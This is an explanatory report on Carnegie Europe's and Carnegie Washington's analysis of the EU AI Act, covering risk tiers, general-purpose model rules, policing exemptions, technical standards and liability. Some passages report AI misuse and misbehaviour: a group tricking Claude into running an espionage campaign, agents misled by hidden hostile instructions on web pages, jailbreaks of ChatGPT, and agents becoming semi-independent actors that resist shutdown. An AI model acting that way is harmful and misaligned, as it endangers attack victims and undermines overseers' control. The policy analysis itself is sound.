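# Carnegie Europe's research and commentary on the EU AI Act

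## What is Carnegie Europe, and what has it published on the EU AI Act?

Carnegie Europe is the Brussels centre of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign-policy think tank based in Washington, DC. Most of its output concerns war, diplomacy and European politics. Since about 2019 its researchers have also followed EU policy on artificial intelligence, including the AI Act, the EU regulation on AI that came into force in August 2024. Between July 2020 and June 2025 the centre published about nine pieces on this subject, several of which discuss the Act only in passing. One researcher, Raluca Csernatoni, wrote or co-wrote all of them.

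The Endowment takes no position on the Act. Its publications end with a notice that "Carnegie does not take institutional positions on public policy issues" and that the views are the author's. Any view cited as "Carnegie Europe's position" on the AI Act is therefore that of an individual author, who is almost always the same person.

Csernatoni is a fellow at the Brussels centre. The Carnegie Endowment's *Raluca Csernatoni* page lists her field as European security and defence, with a focus on new technologies such as AI. She has a doctorate in international relations and is a professor at the Brussels School of Governance. In line with this background, she treats the Act as part of a competition between powers. Sinan Ülgen, the centre's other author on EU technology policy, wrote one piece with her in 2025 and commented on drafts of another.

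The technical work on the Act came from Washington, where Hadrien Pouget was an associate fellow in the Carnegie Endowment's Technology and International Affairs Program. He has since left. According to his Carnegie page, he is a computer scientist who had published on testing machine-learning systems at Oxford before he turned to the AI Act and its technical standards, which define what compliance means in practice for engineers. The Brussels and Washington researchers were in contact, and Csernatoni thanked Pouget for comments on her main paper. The Endowment's website makes the groups easy to confuse because it shows that paper, which came from Brussels, beside a box for the Europe Program in Washington, a third group. An author's position is a better guide to which group produced a paper.

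### The Act in brief

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021. The elected European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, each drew up amendments. The three then reached a political deal in December 2023 in a closed negotiation called a trilogue. Parliament approved the final text on 13 March 2024, and the Council followed in May. The law came into force on 1 August. Its duties begin in stages, and according to Samila's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, an interview with the Act's chief architect, Gabriele Mazzini, it is due to take full effect by mid-2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying some of those stages in a package called the AI omnibus.

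The Act takes a risk-based approach: what a company must do depends on what its AI is for.

| Risk level | Example | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unacceptable | Scoring people by their social behaviour | Ban |
| High | Software that screens job applicants | Risk management, documentation and human oversight |
| Limited | A chatbot | Users must learn that they are dealing with a machine |
| Minimal | A spam filter | No special duties |

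General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, cannot be classified by a single use, so the negotiators wrote separate rules for them. Every provider must supply technical documentation, comply with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk" (the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm), must also test and secure their models, assess the risks and report serious incidents.

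National market surveillance authorities check AI systems in their own countries, while the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. A panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office to systemic risks. Fines for banned uses can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### Before there was a bill

Csernatoni was already asking whether the EU's talk of leading on ethical AI had substance in *An Ambitious Agenda or Big Words?* (2019), which she wrote for the Egmont Institute, a Belgian think tank. Carnegie's first substantial publication, *Europe and AI* (Brattberg, Csernatoni and Rugova, 2020), came out in July 2020 and was produced mostly in Washington. Erik Brattberg directed the Endowment's Europe Program there, and Venesa Rugova was its research assistant. Csernatoni was then a visiting researcher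 in Brussels.

Brattberg and colleagues were responding to a Commission white paper of February 2020, a consultation document that floated mandatory requirements for "high-risk" AI and a voluntary label for the rest. Only one of their eleven recommendations dealt directly with what the rules should look like. Some of the others concerned the conditions for having an AI industry, such as completing the EU's digital single market, aligning national AI strategies and keeping British researchers in EU projects after Brexit. The rest concerned defence and cooperation with the United States and Japan. Brattberg and colleagues wanted the EU to become a global standard setter, and they counted on the "Brussels effect", the legal scholar Anu Bradford's name for the EU's power to set rules that firms and governments elsewhere adopt because its market is so large. But they warned the Commission against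 an overly legalistic, top-down approach. They thought that rules laid down in advance might stifle a technology that was still emerging, and that companies could be left to regulate themselves where the risk was low. They also wanted any new law to be enforceable and not to duplicate the EU's data-protection regulation, the GDPR.

Some of this advice matches what followed. The three authors complained that the white paper did not define high risk clearly, and the 2021 proposal included a list of high-risk uses. The light regulation they recommended for low-risk systems resembles the Act's bottom tier. These similarities are weak evidence of influence, though, since the Commission's white paper had already proposed exempting low-risk systems from the mandatory requirements. The paper is more useful as a record of what the three thought before the Commission proposed a law. They believed the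 EU's regulatory power was real, doubted that it could make up for weak investment, and worried more about overregulation than Csernatoni did five years later.

### A thin record until 2023

Carnegie Europe does not seem to have published a piece devoted to the April 2021 proposal for the AI Act. *The EU's Rise as a Defense Technological Power* (Csernatoni, August 2021) is about technological sovereignty, meaning the EU's aim of controlling or producing the technologies it depends on. It discusses the proposal in a few paragraphs near the end, after the European Defence Fund, semiconductors and 5G.

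Those paragraphs convey the main idea. Csernatoni explained that the Commission meant to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself, listed the four risk categories, and noted that national authorities would handle enforcement. She also advised readers to temper their expectations of global influence, which she thought might be decided in talks with the United States. The summary is incomplete on one point, because she placed all remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd, in the high-risk category, while the proposal also prohibited the police from using it live in public places, with exceptions. That prohibition became one of the most contested parts of the negotiation.

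A year later, Csernatoni and Mavrona (2022) read the draft Act more closely in *The Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity Nexus*, comparing it with the proposal for NIS 2, an EU directive on the security of essential services such as electricity, banking and transport. They found little overlap between the two texts. The NIS 2 proposal required operators of critical infrastructure to report incidents but had no provisions for the AI systems these operators increasingly run. The draft AI Act did cover such systems, and it made manufacturers and sellers responsible for protecting them against AI-specific attacks such as "poisoning", in which an intruder feeds a system altered data to change its behaviour. From this Csernatoni and Mavrona inferred, "via conjecture" as they put it, that the Act would give some protection to large systems that depend on AI. They could not tell from the draft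 whether the private vendor or the public authorities would have to respond and repair the damage after a successful attack. This point is narrow, but Csernatoni's later and better-known papers contain few points as specific about the legal text.

### The publications from 2023 on

ChatGPT, released in November 2022, changed the pace. From October 2023 the pieces come every few months:

- On 19 October 2023, with the trilogue still under way, Csernatoni (2023), in *Generative AI Poses Challenges for Europe*, a post on the centre's blog *Strategic Europe*, advised Brussels on how to handle models that generate text and images.
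- On 30 January 2024, after the December deal, Csernatoni (2024), in *How the EU Can Navigate the Geopolitics of AI*, another blog post, asked whether the EU had the influence to shape global rules.
- On 6 March 2024 came the longest treatment of the Act, Csernatoni (2024), in *Charting the Geopolitics and European Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a research paper that places the law among rival powers, rival rule books and competing stories about what AI will do.
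- On 12 December 2024 Csernatoni (2024), in *Europe’s Wake-Up Call for Tech Leadership*, a blog post, called for investment so that Europe's digital future would not hang on American elections.
- On 20 May 2025 Csernatoni (2025), in *The EU’s AI Power Play*, the second research paper, criticised the Commission's turn towards deregulation.
- In June 2025 Csernatoni and Ülgen (2025), in *Can the EU Achieve Its Tech Ambitions?*, discussed the EU's pursuit of digital autonomy in question-and-answer form.

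The subject changed in 2026. Csernatoni and Patryk Pawlak published *When AI Agents Attack*, a paper on cyberattacks by autonomous AI agents. Bradford, who is also a nonresident scholar at Carnegie, joined Rosa Balfour and Noah Barkin on the centre's podcast, Europe Inside Out, for *Can Europe Rival the United States and China?*, a debate on whether Europe can turn its rulemaking power into competitiveness.

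The Washington programme's main contribution, *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024), appeared one day before Csernatoni's long paper of March 2024. It is about how standards could be detailed enough to give companies legal clarity but flexible enough for a changing technology. The two papers cover nearly separate subjects, since this one deals with product safety engineering and Csernatoni's with world politics.

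Csernatoni finished the March 2024 paper after two parliamentary committees had backed the text on 13 February, by 71 votes to 8, but before the full Parliament voted. She expected that vote in April, and it took place a week after she published. She also wrote in one place that the law would enter into force "by 2026". It entered into force in summer 2024, and 2026 was when most of its duties were due to apply. Her paper therefore describes the December 2023 deal, and the final law is a safer source for exact duties and dates. Neither of her two long papers is a legal commentary on the regulation as adopted.

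### Who paid for it

The posts of October 2023 and January 2024 and the article with Mavrona all carry a notice that they were produced "with the financial assistance of the European Union", within EU Cyber Direct, a project that supports the EU's diplomacy on cybersecurity. The notice adds that the contents are the author's sole responsibility and do not reflect the EU's position. Csernatoni is one of the project's team leaders. The two long papers, of March 2024 and May 2025, instead acknowledge the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American philanthropy that funds work on AI. Both sources of money supported a roundtable on military AI that Carnegie Europe organised on 27 October 2023. According to EU Cyber Direct's *Navigating the International and European Governance of Military AI*, the event was part of the project's series and was convened in partnership with the Endowment's McGovern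 AI grant.

The EU paid for some of this commentary on its own law, which is a reason to read it carefully but only weak evidence that Csernatoni's conclusions are biased. In the EU-funded post of January 2024, she doubted that the EU could rely on the Brussels effect, and in the EU-funded article of 2022, she and Mavrona called the EU's arrangements for AI and cybersecurity highly fragmented. Her position also didn't change with the funder. The last sentence of the January post calls the EU's commitment to responsible AI "commendable" and then lists what the EU still has to do. Almost the same sentence appears in the conclusion of the March paper, which the foundation supported.

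The money may have had more effect on the choice of subject. A project on cyber diplomacy is more likely to cover partnerships and international norms than whether a hospital can document its diagnostic software. Csernatoni's training would have led her to the same subjects, so the two influences are hard to separate. She also shares a premise with her public funder. In both the EU-financed pieces and the foundation-backed papers, she questions how the EU regulates AI and whether it invests enough, but never whether it was right to pass a general AI law.

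## Does its analysis support sorting AI by risk, and does that work for general-purpose models?

Csernatoni supports the Act's risk-based approach, though she asserts the case for it more than she argues it. In March 2024 she wrote that most AI systems carry little or no risk and can help with social problems, so the law should focus on the few that threaten safety or rights. She cites a Commission web page about the Act as her source for the scheme. She did not examine whether the list of high-risk uses is the right one, or whether systems in the lower tiers do more harm than their classification suggests.

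A year later, in May 2025, Csernatoni used the same feature to defend the Act against the charge that it stifles European companies. She argued that a law that leaves most systems free of heavy obligations hardly amounts to overreach. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the Act regulates everything, but it answers complaints about cost less well. A start-up that sells only hiring software must still meet all the high-risk requirements, even if most other systems don't have to.

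Her doubts in the March 2024 paper are more useful than her praise. AI systems change after a company sells them, so she wanted quality checks and risk management to continue along the whole chain of firms that build and use a system, and she was unsure the rules could adapt. She also expected loopholes where the Act interacts with other EU laws, but gave no example. She thought civil society groups lacked the time, money and expertise to take part in AI governance. This last doubt matters for the risk tiers because the choice of which uses count as high-risk is partly political, and companies and governments can afford to send more people than these groups can to argue over it.

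### Models without a fixed use

The Act had already fallen behind the technology once, before Parliament voted on it, because the Commission's 2021 proposal contained no explicit rules for general-purpose models, which have no single use to classify.

The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, days after ChatGPT's release, and Parliament followed on 14 June 2023, according to European Sources Online. The Council wanted to extend some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that customers might use for high-risk purposes, and to leave the details to a later Commission act. Parliament instead wrote separate duties for the makers of "foundation models", including reducing foreseeable risks and summarising the copyrighted material used to train generative models.

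In her October 2023 blog post, Csernatoni warned that the Act "may require revisions" to account for advances in generative models. She was right, but the prediction was safe because both institutions had already drafted such revisions and she did not say which she preferred.

France resisted the result longest. Csernatoni reported France's argument that the rules could hold back French start-ups such as Mistral AI, which hoped to rival OpenAI and Google. After the December 2023 deal, France still wanted more protection for trade secrets and a review of the criteria for calling a model a systemic risk. It accepted the text on 2 February 2024, after Germany and Italy had dropped their reservations, but kept its conditions.

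The final law puts general-purpose models in two tiers:

| | Every general-purpose model | Models with systemic risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How to recognise one | Commission guidelines look for training above 10^23 operations and the ability to generate language, images or video | The most advanced models; the law presumes that training above 10^25 operations qualifies |
| Duties | Technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy, a public summary of training content | All of these, plus notifying the Commission, adversarial testing, assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, cybersecurity |
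| Open-source models | Exempt from the documentation duties under certain conditions | No exemption |

Both thresholds count floating-point operations, the single arithmetic steps of a computer, and the upper one is a hundred times the lower. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives the lower figure as an indicator, while the upper one is in the law itself. The upper threshold creates a presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, as its *Article 51* explains. The category changes with the technology, because it covers the most advanced models "at that point in time", according to the Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). The Commission must also amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make it outdated, under a clause that Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* reproduces.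 These provisions answer part of Csernatoni's worry about whether the Act can adapt.

The law still sorts general-purpose models by risk, but it measures their capability instead of their use, with training computation as a rough proxy. A developer with a more efficient method can reach the same capability below the computation threshold, and the threshold doesn't account for tools that a customer later connects to the model.

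The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology lobby group, complained that the December deal "largely departs from the sensible risk-based approach" of the original proposal, according to Biometric Update's *EU’s provisional AI Act deal limits remote biometrics use after marathon negotiation*. It had a point, because the duties in the upper tier apply however the model is used. But a law based only on use would have put the whole burden on whoever builds the final product, often a small firm that cannot inspect the underlying model. The two tiers seem a reasonable fix, and they have survived the Act's first revision so far. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* shows the same classification rule in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

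Csernatoni's paper describes the tiers but doesn't assess whether they are a good substitute for sorting by use. It doesn't give the computing threshold, and it muddles one duty. She wrote that providers of the most capable models must report on energy efficiency until harmonised standards exist. In the final law, providers may rely on the code of practice until those standards exist.

### The argument about extinction risk

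The upper tier concerns large-scale harm, and Csernatoni was suspicious of warnings that AI could cause human extinction. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen quoted it in her State of the Union speech that September. A month later Csernatoni wrote that this framing "seems to feed into the corporate hype machine" and might be a "smokescreen" that distracted policymakers from more pressing risks. She pointed out that technology leaders called for caution and regulation while their companies rushed out new models, and that Amazon invested $4 billion in the AI developer Anthropic less than two weeks after von der Leyen's speech.

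In the March 2024 paper, Csernatoni broadened this by asking who benefits from stories of AI disruption. She asked for more concrete evidence that AI threatens human existence, and cited a warning by Matt O'Shaughnessy, also of Carnegie, that hype about superintelligence could divert attention and resources from present problems.

Asking who benefits from a claim is reasonable, but it does not settle whether the claim is true. She seems to have confused the two questions when she called for debunking such narratives "whether they are true or false", since a true narrative cannot be debunked. She also did not show that the companies benefited from the rules that followed. France fought the systemic-risk criteria partly on behalf of its own AI firms, which suggests that those firms saw the criteria as a burden. Large American companies may have seen them differently because they can absorb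 compliance costs more easily, but she offered no evidence on that.

The text of the Act is evidence against her claim about distraction. Negotiators heard a great deal about extinction in 2023, but they still banned social scoring and emotion recognition at work, and set requirements for hiring software. Recital 110, which explains systemic risk, covers major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, problems of human control over AI, discrimination and disinformation. The July 2025 code of practice lists four risks that providers of the most capable models should assess in particular: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Talk of catastrophe did not keep other harms out of the Act, though it could still draw staff and money away from them when authorities apply the law.

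The evidence has also changed. *Governing Military AI Amid a Geopolitical Minefield* (Csernatoni, July 2024) still described AI risks as "speculative and hyped" next to the atomic bomb, though potentially catastrophic. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) recounts how a Chinese state-sponsored group tricked Anthropic's Claude into carrying out an estimated 80 to 90 percent of a 2025 espionage campaign without human guidance. IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks* describes it as apparently the first publicly known case of AI autonomously conducting multi-step attacks on well-defended real targets.

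The other finding they report comes from a government body, the UK AI Security Institute, so there is less reason to suspect corporate hype. The institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic held back from general release in April 2026. The model solved 73 percent of expert-level hacking challenges and was the first to complete a simulated 32-step network intrusion, but it struggled against a hardened network with active defenders. The two findings show that severe risks from general-purpose models were worth regulating before the evidence was complete, though neither shows that AI could cause extinction.

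Csernatoni's position has moved accordingly, though she has not said so. The March 2024 paper already contained a tension, because it ended by suggesting that a détente in the AI race might be crucial to humanity's long-term safety. In May 2025 she wrote that the race for artificial general intelligence "could exacerbate existential risks". In 2026 she and Pawlak warned of loss of control as a distinct problem, in which systems built as tools become "semi-independent threat actors" that people struggle to redirect or shut down. Neither later paper mentions the smokescreen argument.

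The 2026 paper also returns to her doubt about whether the Act can keep up. An AI agent is a model that chooses its own next steps and can use tools such as a browser or an email account. Csernatoni and Pawlak argue that checking a product before sale suits software that behaves the same way every time, but an agent may behave differently once it has new tools or reads a web page containing hidden hostile instructions. They want companies to limit what agents can reach, log their actions and suspend them when their behaviour changes.

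This is a strong objection to classifying a product permanently, but their account of the law is incomplete. They describe the Act as a few bans plus obligations on high-risk systems, omitting the duties for models with systemic risk, which are the most relevant to Claude. They also say that Europe asks too little of the organisations that use AI. *Article 26* of the Act already sets out duties close to what they propose, requiring users of high-risk systems to monitor them, keep logs for at least six months, and suspend a system that appears dangerous. But these duties apply only to high-risk systems, and an office assistant that reads confidential email usually won't be classified as one. Their complaint therefore holds for many of the agents they worry about.

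### Facial recognition by police

Parliament had wanted a complete ban on live facial recognition in public places. The final Article 5 prohibits police from using it, with three exceptions that the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls narrow. Broadly, these cover searches for victims, serious threats such as terrorism, and searches for suspects in listed crimes. A court or an independent administrative authority must authorise each use in advance. In an emergency, police may start first and request authorisation within 24 hours, according to the text that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces.

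Recorded footage follows different rules, and Csernatoni's account of them needs correcting. She wrote in March 2024, citing a Politico article from that January, that last-minute changes let police use facial recognition on recorded video "without requiring judicial approval". Article 26(10) of the law as adopted requires police to request authorisation, beforehand or within 48 hours, when they search recordings for a particular suspect or convicted person. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the personal data linked to the search.

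Her version is partly right, though. The authority can be an administrative body instead of a court, provided its decision is binding and a court can review it. Unlike Article 5, this paragraph does not expressly require the body to be independent. Police also need no authorisation for the initial identification of a potential suspect if they act on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. That exception could cover much ordinary police work, such as identifying someone filmed by a shop's security camera.

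Even then, Article 26 also forbids untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat or a missing person, and police may not rely on a match alone to make a decision that harms someone legally. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 95* adds that searches should use a closed set of lawfully obtained footage. Member states may also pass stricter laws.

Elsewhere in the same paper she made the rules sound tougher than they are. She described searches of recordings as targeting people convicted or suspected of serious crimes, but Article 26 refers only to "a criminal offence". In November 2025 the Commission also proposed delaying the high-risk rules, which include these safeguards.

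### National security and the military

Article 2 excludes AI used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" from the Act, whether a state body or a private company does the work (wording as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*). In May 2025 Csernatoni described this as "effectively permitting" governments to use AI for mass surveillance in public spaces, for example at protests or borders. She blamed a coalition of member states led by France, and said the exemption extends to private companies and potentially third countries that supply police forces.

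She is right about private companies. But Article 2 only exempts some systems from the Act; it does not give any government the power to watch people. Policing a protest is normally law enforcement, which the Act covers, and the Act lists several uses of AI in border control as high-risk. The exemption also applies only to systems used "exclusively" for exempt purposes, so the Act covers an intelligence agency's system if it also serves the police.

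Other laws remain in force. In Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou explains that the EU's Court of Justice reads national-security exceptions narrowly. In a 2020 ruling, *La Quadrature du Net*, the court limited them to activities the state carries out without private parties. EU data-protection law and the Charter of Fundamental Rights therefore still apply if an agency uses personal data that an internet provider collected. The European Convention on Human Rights has no general exclusion for national security. Vogiatzoglou also thinks Article 2 of the AI Act conflicts with the court's case law, and that a future ruling could narrow the article.

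The danger Csernatoni describes is still real. Member states share no common definition of national security, and Verfassungsblog reports fears that governments will stretch the term to cover matters such as border management. Some European governments have used Pegasus spyware against journalists and politicians, which sets a bad precedent. Article 2 leaves a gap that a government could abuse for surveillance, but the phrase "effectively permitting" goes too far.

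Csernatoni's criticism on the military side is more about policy than law, and it is more persuasive. In July 2024 she argued that the case for leaving military AI to national governments was becoming "increasingly feeble", because the technology's effects cross borders and the European Defence Fund already shows that member states can cooperate on defence. The problem has become more pressing since. According to Tech Policy Press' *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, European defence companies are developing and deploying AI under the exemption while the Commission is still finalising guidance on the Act.

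The legal obstacle is considerable, however. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* bases the military exclusion partly on the EU treaties, which leave national security to the member states, and Csernatoni acknowledges that defence is not an EU competence. She proposes a separate EU framework for military and dual-use AI, meaning AI with both civilian and military uses, modelled on the Act's risk tiers. In 2025 she added licensing and common export checks. General-purpose models would create the same difficulty for this framework as they did for the original Act, because a developer releasing a model often cannot know whether a customer will use it to schedule deliveries or to choose targets.

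## Does it expect the Act to be enforceable?

Csernatoni expected difficulties, but she mostly described who would enforce the Act and did not examine how. In March 2024 she listed the national authorities, the AI Office and the scientific panel. She wrote that "resource constraints loom large" at the AI Office and wondered which countries would lend it the most experts, but she gave no budget or staff numbers. She also called the office the first body in the world that would enforce binding rules on AI, although her paper mentions China's 2023 measures on generative AI, which were already binding.

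She gave the maximum fine for supplying authorities with incorrect information as 1.5 percent of turnover, the figure in the Council's announcement of the December 2023 deal, but Article 99 of the final law sets it at €7.5 million or 1 percent. The article keeps the maximum she gave for banned uses, and the next level of up to €15 million or 3 percent for most other breaches. The limit is the higher of the two amounts, or the lower for small and medium-sized companies.

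Two of her other doubts, about loopholes and civil society's resources, closely resemble points made five months earlier in *A Letter to the EU's Future AI Office* (2023), by Pouget and Johann Laux, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute. Their letter gives an example of a loophole, which her paper does not. Some AI counts as high-risk only if another EU law requires an outside body to check the product. Software that stops a robot from hitting people might have escaped the high-risk rules, because official guidance on the Machinery Directive did not treat software as a "safety component". A new machinery regulation, due to apply from 2027, largely closed this gap.

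### The argument from Washington

The Endowment's technology programme in Washington examined enforcement in much more depth than the Brussels centre did. Most of this work is by Pouget, who has since moved to the UK AI Security Institute.

*Institutional Context* (Pouget, 2022) explained that the Act is a product-safety law that follows the New Legislative Framework, a template for EU product laws dating from 2008. The Act sets only "essential requirements", which deliberately leave out technical detail. CEN and CENELEC, two standards bodies independent of the EU, then write technical standards that turn these requirements into tests and procedures. Once the Commission approves a standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard, and authorities presume that a company following it complies with the Act. Companies may ignore the standards, but then they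 must usually show that their own method is at least as good.

Before a product goes on sale, either its maker or an accredited outside assessor, called a notified body, checks it against the requirements. The product then gets the CE mark, and national authorities can still remove it from the market if it turns out to be unsafe.

This system has worked for machines. Pouget and Laux pointed out that the Machinery Directive of 2006 contains requirements as general as reducing risks "as far as possible", and that 901 harmonised standards now spell out what this means, including half a dozen for steel wire ropes. But the standard setters had decades of experience with machines and many older standards to draw on. They had 485 standards ready when the directive took effect, three years after it passed, and they have since withdrawn 413 and added many more. They had less time to write standards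 for AI and far less to build on.

Pouget (2023) also doubted that anyone could write good standards for AI. In *The EU's AI Act Is Barreling Toward AI Standards That Do Not Exist*, published in January, he argued that nobody knew how to test neural networks, the systems behind most recent progress, well enough to trust them in high-risk uses. Some image-recognition networks had learned to recognise the background of a picture instead of the object in it. Users got ChatGPT to produce potentially dangerous content within hours, although its developers had tested it to prevent this. He concluded that a standard for "accuracy" or "robustness" would leave large gaps, and he didn't think human oversight would fill them, because the tools for explaining a network's decisions were also unreliable.

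Pouget saw three possible outcomes. The standards bodies, where industry has strong influence, might write weak standards that let dangerous systems through. He thought this was the most likely result if the EU left the work entirely to them. They might instead write vague standards, or fail to finish them in time, and assessors and national authorities would then have to decide case by case, which would be expensive and produce inconsistent results. Or the EU could accept that some complex systems cannot meet the requirements and keep them off the market, which Pouget was prepared to defend.

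### Three gaps in the standards

In March 2024, Pouget and Ranj Zuhdi, a consultant on medical software, made this argument more concrete by comparing AI with medical devices, machinery and conventional software.

Pouget and Zuhdi began with risk assessment. A manufacturer normally lists what could go wrong, rates each hazard by severity and likelihood, and plots the ratings on a grid. A hazard that is likely to kill someone needs fixing, while a rare and trivial one may be tolerable. This method suits physical injuries, but the Act also covers risks to fundamental rights, of which the EU Charter contains fifty, and there is no accepted scale for the severity of a breach of privacy. Existing risk-management standards require companies to decide which risks are acceptable but give little help in doing so. They recommended that the Commission fill this gap with guidelines or "common specifications",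 which are technical rules it writes itself. The Commission could define levels of severity for each right and agree limits with civil society.

Standards for reducing risk were also weak. In established industries, designers first remove a hazard, for example by rounding the edges of a surgical instrument, then add protective measures, and finally warn the user. IEC 61508, an international standard for the safety of electronic systems, defines four safety levels and prescribes measures for each. It recommends against AI in safety-critical systems because engineers cannot check an AI system piece by piece as they would ordinary software. The standards written for AI were much vaguer. The Commission's Joint Research Centre examined eight promising ones and rated the maturity and detail of every one as middling or poor. Another standard, from the engineers' association IEEE, defines five levels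 of transparency but doesn't link them to risk, so a developer cannot tell which level a product needs.

Pouget and Zuhdi wanted the standards bodies to state which technologies and uses each standard covers, and to adapt general standards to particular industries. They also wanted the EU to invest in AI experts for national authorities and notified bodies, because vague standards leave more to the judgement of whoever applies them.

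General-purpose models are also hard to cover because risk standards are written for products with an intended use. The same model can give medical advice or conduct a job interview, and each use calls for different tests. Existing standards are also written for developers who control the data and design of their product, but many companies now build on a model that someone else trained. Pouget and Zuhdi recommended that standards bodies clarify which existing standards apply to these models, what their makers must disclose, and how companies building on them should test them. They found a precedent in medical software, where manufacturers must assess any off-the-shelf component and add their own controls if its supplier provides too little documentation.

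### An example: software that screens CVs

Software that sorts CVs for recruiters, which the Act classes as high-risk, shows how hard the first gap is to close. The Act requires the software's provider to use data with "appropriate statistical properties", make sure people can oversee the system effectively, and reduce risks until those that remain are "acceptable". A useful standard would have to specify which groups of applicants to compare, what to measure, how large a difference is too large, and who decides.

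Pouget and Zuhdi suggested one possible answer for systems that evaluate people for jobs: a consistent 20 percent disparity in scores between groups, such as men and women, would trigger further investigation. This is clear and easy to check, but it could miss serious discrimination. Suppose men score 60 points on average and women 51, a gap of 15 percent, so the software passes. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12 points, and the employer interviews only applicants who score more than 70, about 20 percent of the men would get an interview but only 6 percent of the women.

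Comparing interview rates instead of average scores would catch this. But the employer chooses the cut-off, often after buying the software, so the standard would also have to specify which cut-offs the provider must test. The provider would also need to know applicants' race to check for racial bias, and a CV usually doesn't state it.

*Standard Setting* (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2022, updated 2025) contrasts AI with food safety, where a standard can set a maximum lead content in parts per million, and explains why experts are unlikely to find similar numbers for AI. CEN and CENELEC's standard setters also feel they have neither the expertise nor the authority to set limits on risks to fundamental rights, and consumer and digital-rights groups don't want them to. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (Gornet, 2024) goes further and argues that no technical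 standard can certify respect for fundamental rights, because violations depend on context and need a judge.

Pouget and Laux offered a more modest alternative, a standard that requires companies to publish a minimum set of measurements and lets others decide what is acceptable. This looks like the most workable option for CV software, since engineers can agree on how to measure a gap without deciding whether it is lawful. But it would give companies less of the legal certainty that is the main reason for having harmonised standards.

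Csernatoni did not address this problem. In May 2025 she wrote that serious developers "already comply with the legislation" through documentation and quality checks. The high-risk rules did not yet apply, and there were no harmonised standards to check her claim against.

### Compensation for people whom AI harms

The Act sets rules for companies but does not give victims a right to compensation. The Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive for this purpose in September 2022. Its main tool was a "presumption of causality". In an ordinary negligence case, the victim must prove the defendant's fault, the damage, and that the fault caused the damage. The last step is hard when the cause lies inside an opaque AI system. Under the proposal, a victim who proved the fault and showed that the AI's output led to the damage could ask the court to presume that the fault caused the output,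 if this was reasonably likely. The defendant could then try to disprove it.

In its 2025 work programme, the Commission said it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive. In May 2025 Csernatoni called this the best example of the Commission's turn towards deregulation and argued that it left victims with "risks without rights". She wrote that the Act controls which systems reach the market, whereas the directive would have dealt with any harm they caused afterwards. She was most concerned about discrimination, breaches of personal rights, and purely financial losses.

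According to Csernatoni, critics of the directive thought it fitted badly with existing law, including the EU's product liability rules and national liability laws, and feared legal uncertainty and extra costs for companies. Their argument is strongest for physical harm, because the EU has revised its Product Liability Directive to cover software, with its own presumptions for technically complex cases. The new rules apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. They cover death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss, so the critics' point about duplication is much weaker for the harms that worried Csernatoni.

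"Risks without rights" is still an exaggeration. If CV software unfairly rejects a woman, she can sue the employer under EU equality law, which already shifts the burden of proof once she presents facts that suggest discrimination. Suing the software company would be harder, and the directive might have helped her there. But it would only have made existing claims easier to prove, without creating a right to compensation for financial loss in countries whose law doesn't recognise one.

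Pouget and Laux also cared about liability because a company that may have to pay for harm has an incentive to find out what its system could do wrong, a reason Csernatoni doesn't mention. The withdrawal weakened that incentive while the standards were still missing.

### The standards are late, and so are the high-risk rules

Pouget was right to doubt the timing. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to deliver the standards for high-risk systems by April 2025, according to *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. The two bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems, came out in October 2026, when the rest were still in development.

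This does not prove his stronger claim that good AI standards are technically impossible. Pouget, Holtman and Emborg describe more ordinary causes of delay. CEN and CENELEC do not pay the experts who draft the standards, the experts have to reach consensus, and national bodies often want opposite changes. Standards for medical devices and radio equipment were late too. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's AI standard setters face hard balancing act with disappointment in sight* that the standards might not fully cover the Act's rules even if they arrived in time.

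The EU responded in a way that was not among Pouget's three outcomes: it moved the deadline. The Commission proposed the AI omnibus on 19 November 2025, Parliament approved the agreed text on 16 June 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have applied. The missing standards were one of the stated reasons for the delay. The main dates are now:

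| Date | What applies |
| --- | --- |
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office's enforcement powers over those providers; transparency rules for chatbots and deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for stand-alone uses such as hiring, 16 months later than planned |
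| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, 12 months later than planned |

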